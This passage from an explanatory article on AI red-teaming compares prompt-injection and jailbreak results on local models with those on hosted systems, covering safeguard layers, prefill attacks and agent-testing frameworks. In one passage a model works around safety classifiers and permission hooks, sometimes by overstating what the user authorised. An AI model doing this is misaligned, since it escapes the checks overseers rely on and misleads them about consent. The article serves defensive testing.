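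VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own products, such as Claude in Chrome, and that the API comes without those safeguards. If a travel company builds a browsing agent on the Opus 4.8 API, 31.5% is a better starting estimate than 0.5%. Comparable figures may not be available for other developers' models. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for resistance to known injections, and Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3.

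### Tools and permissions

*How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes a method, developed at the security company Snyk, that treats risk as the likelihood of a successful attack multiplied by its impact. Impact depends mostly on what the agent can reach. Likelihood depends on the agent's tools and instructions as well as on the model and the attacker.

Hofer and colleagues put each model into four roles and score its risk from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 91 as a human resources assistant, 100 as a coding agent, 108 as a personal assistant and 152 as a chatbot, so a result from one role is a poor estimate for another. The roles involve different attack goals, so the higher chatbot score does not mean that taking away Terra's tools would make it less safe.

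VentureBeat gives a more extreme example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Injections never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model used a graphical interface. A zero in one setting may just mean that nobody has yet built a good attacker for it, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic later had Gray Swan train a stronger attacker for coding because the existing one could not break Anthropic's latest models. The new attacker broke more than half of the scenarios against Opus 4.8.

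Permissions can also differ between users of the same product. Anthropic lets administrators on its Enterprise plan choose which tools each role in a company can use. An injection that reads the payroll through the finance director's assistant might fail on an intern's because the intern's has no payroll tool. Testers therefore need to try an attack from the accounts that matter most, and they can't practise choosing those accounts on a local chatbot that has none.

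### Accounts

There is less public evidence about account enforcement than about any other layer. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers sent hundreds of thousands of queries about weapons, and an ordinary customer would probably be stopped before sending that many. Their results therefore show how well the filters work against people who can keep trying, but not how much protection account enforcement adds.

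A rough calculation suggests that this protection could be large. Suppose a provider bans an account after 1,000 suspicious queries, and one query in 53,000 finds a high-risk vulnerability. The attacker then has about a 2% chance of finding one before the ban. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because attackers can open new accounts, develop attacks elsewhere or spread out their queries to avoid notice, and their chances change as they learn. A local model has no such limit, so it is useful for practice but doesn't show how easily a provider would notice an attack.

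Accounts also determine which system a tester gets. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some safeguards for life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted, so a verified biologist and an ordinary customer can get different answers from the same weights. An account's age can matter too. Some software changes earlier parts of a conversation and then sends back reasoning that the model produced later in that conversation. Fable 5.1 rejects such requests by default on accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, while Fable 5.2 rejects them on every account. The same request to Fable 5.1 could therefore work from an older account and fail from a newer one.

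### Changes without a new model name

Providers can change the layers around a model while its name stays the same. Anthropic measured the effect of such changes for its browser extension, using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
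| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely lowered the attack success rate on Opus 4.5, while the new ones cut it by more than 80%. Upgrading the safeguards on Sonnet 4.5 lowered the rate more than switching to Opus 4.5 with the old ones. A tester who measured the extension before and after the upgrade might have credited the model with an improvement that came entirely from the software around it.

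Sometimes the change is hard to see even during testing. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that would limit its help with building advanced AI models, for instance by modifying the prompt, without telling the user. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. Flagged requests on that subject now go to Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in its system card, but a tester who had not read the card could have taken the weaker answers as evidence of what the model could do.

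One precaution is to record the date, product, account type and any notice that another model has answered, as well as the model's name. Rerunning a few old attacks at the start of each session would also help. If their success rates have all shifted, something in the system has probably changed.

### Controls that only a local user may have

Tests on a local model can also be misleading because the tester has more control than a real attacker would. Someone who runs an open-weight model can write the beginning of its reply and let it continue from there. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that attacks using this control were consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time, though some large reasoning models resisted the more generic ones.

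A hosted service may not let users set the start of the model's reply. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not allow it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, a company whose software had to adapt to the change. Attacks that depend on this control then cannot be used, regardless of the model's own training. Struppek and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their study does not measure how often such attacks carry over. Some providers do allow the control, and the attacks might work there.

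Other settings raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes say that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user changes the temperature from its default. A tester who finds that an attack works on a local model only at an unusual temperature can't try it at that temperature on those models.

Test software can also give an attacker unrealistic powers. Hofer and colleagues' system rewinds the agent after each failed injection, so the attacker can try a new version from the same point. This makes the test efficient and repeatable, but someone who emails a stranger's assistant can't rewind it and usually can't see how it responded.

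Testers can correct for this by noting which controls each successful attack used, then repeating the attack with only the controls a real attacker would have. If 30 of 100 attacks work with full control and 4 work with the real attacker's controls, the 4 are the relevant result for a hosted chatbot. The 30 still matter to a company that plans to release the weights.

### Testing the whole agent

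A model that passes a test on its own can still fail when connected to a tool that returns poisoned data. In August 2026, Red Hat introduced MiDojo, an open-source framework for testing the agent that a company plans to deploy. It uses several ideas from AgentDojo, but AgentDojo requires testers to rebuild the agent's surroundings in a simulation, so it tests a copy of the agent.

MiDojo instead puts fake tools between the real agent and the outside world. Suppose a company's assistant reads calendar invitations and calls the fake calendar tool to get today's events. The tool can fetch the real events, add an invitation that contains an injection, and return the result in the usual format. MiDojo can also capture what the assistant tries to do next, such as send an email. The assistant needs no changes and has no sign that a test is under way.

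Each test scores the agent separately on resisting the attack and on finishing its task. An agent that refused to read any invitation would do well on the first and badly on the second. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, coding attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7 (2.09% of single attempts, compared with 0.43%), but Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 the better compromise because it mistook harmless content for an attack less often.

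MiDojo also checks whether the attack reached the agent. If it did not, the result counts as not applicable. This matters a great deal when the stand-in is a weak model, because it may get lost before it finds the poisoned data. Imagine 100 test runs with each of two models:

| | Runs in which the agent read the injection | Runs in which it obeyed | Obeyed, share of all runs | Obeyed, share of runs in which it read the injection |
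|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Strong model | 90 | 18 | 18% | 20% |

The strong model is slightly better at resisting injections but much better at reaching them, so it looks nearly twice as vulnerable when all runs are counted. An operator should look at both figures, since the 18% is closer to the harm customers would experience.

If a fake tool in MiDojo captures a payment request without forwarding it, the test shows that the agent tried to pay, but not whether the bank's own checks would have blocked the payment. To find out, the tester would have to forward the request to a safe copy of the payment system. Red Hat's announcement offers arguments but no attack success rates, so there is no measurement yet of how far MiDojo's results differ from those of a simulation.

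### Weak and strong models reveal different faults

One of Hofer and colleagues' test agents shows how a model's good behaviour can hide a bad design. The agent answers employees' questions about their own pay. Its salary tool returns any employee's record without checking who is asking. The only protection is a rule in the system prompt telling the model never to reveal other people's data.

A robust model that follows the rule would make this system look safe, while a weak one would reveal someone else's salary and so help the tester find the missing check. Red Hat's earlier tests with a safety-removed model used the same principle. The fault is in the tool, so it remains whichever model the company uses, and the next jailbreak or a switch to a cheaper model could make it serious again.

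Weak models miss a different kind of fault, one that takes skill to exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further.

Capable models may also work around controls that nobody asked them to attack. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (software checks that approve or block an agent's actions). Sometimes it did so by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, but at that rate a busy agent that produced a million outputs could still have up to 100 of them.

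These differences support Roy Belio's advice to test with both the production model and a cooperative one. A company should also retest when it upgrades to a stronger model, even if that model scores better on injection benchmarks.

### Which skills carry over

No study has followed testers from a local model to a production system and measured each of their skills. Most of the evidence is about attacks and systems rather than testers, so several of these placements are inferences.

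| Skill or result | Likely to carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling: working out who might attack, how and why | Yes | Reasoning |
| Scoping: agreeing what to test and what is off limits | Yes | Reasoning |
| Logging | Yes, but there is more to record | Reasoning, with evidence on what to record |
| Judging whether an attack really worked | Mostly | Reasoning, with evidence that mistakes are common |
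| Finding design faults | Yes, if the tools and permissions are the same | Some evidence and reasoning |
| Particular wordings | Retest | Evidence from replayed attacks |
| Success rates | Retest | Strong evidence from before-and-after tests |
| Severity | Retest | Evidence from capability tests, and reasoning |

Threat modelling should carry over because its main questions do not depend on the model: who can put text in front of the agent, and what can the agent then do? However, the skill only carries over if testers have practised it, and training targets with a fixed secret don't require it.

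Scoping is harder in production, where a test can touch the client's systems, the model provider's systems and real customers' data. The habit of agreeing limits in advance still applies, but the tester has to learn whose permission is needed for each.

Results are also harder to judge when a filter can hand the conversation to another model. A tester used to reading local outputs may recognise an answer that only looks harmful but not notice that Opus 4.8 wrote it. With agents, testers judge much of the result by the state of the system instead of the text. Hofer and colleagues check, wherever possible, whether the secret actually reached the attacker's server. A tester can learn to do this just as well on a local agent.

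The case for design faults is the strongest of the five, because Red Hat stopped credential theft by changing the agent's container without changing the model. No one has tested whether people who learn to find such faults in a small practice system also find them in a large one.

An attack's exact wording often fails on a more robust model, as the replays from Gray Swan's competition showed, though the idea behind it may still work. Success rates carry over even less well, since they can change by a factor of 60 when the provider switches on safeguards for the same model.

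Testing on a local model can lead a tester to underestimate or overestimate a jailbreak's severity. A weak model may give useless instructions where a frontier model would give accurate ones, so the tester could dismiss a serious jailbreak. But getting past a production system's filters can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using two methods that had evaded Anthropic's older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The tester therefore has to check the quality of the answers an attacker gets from the production system.
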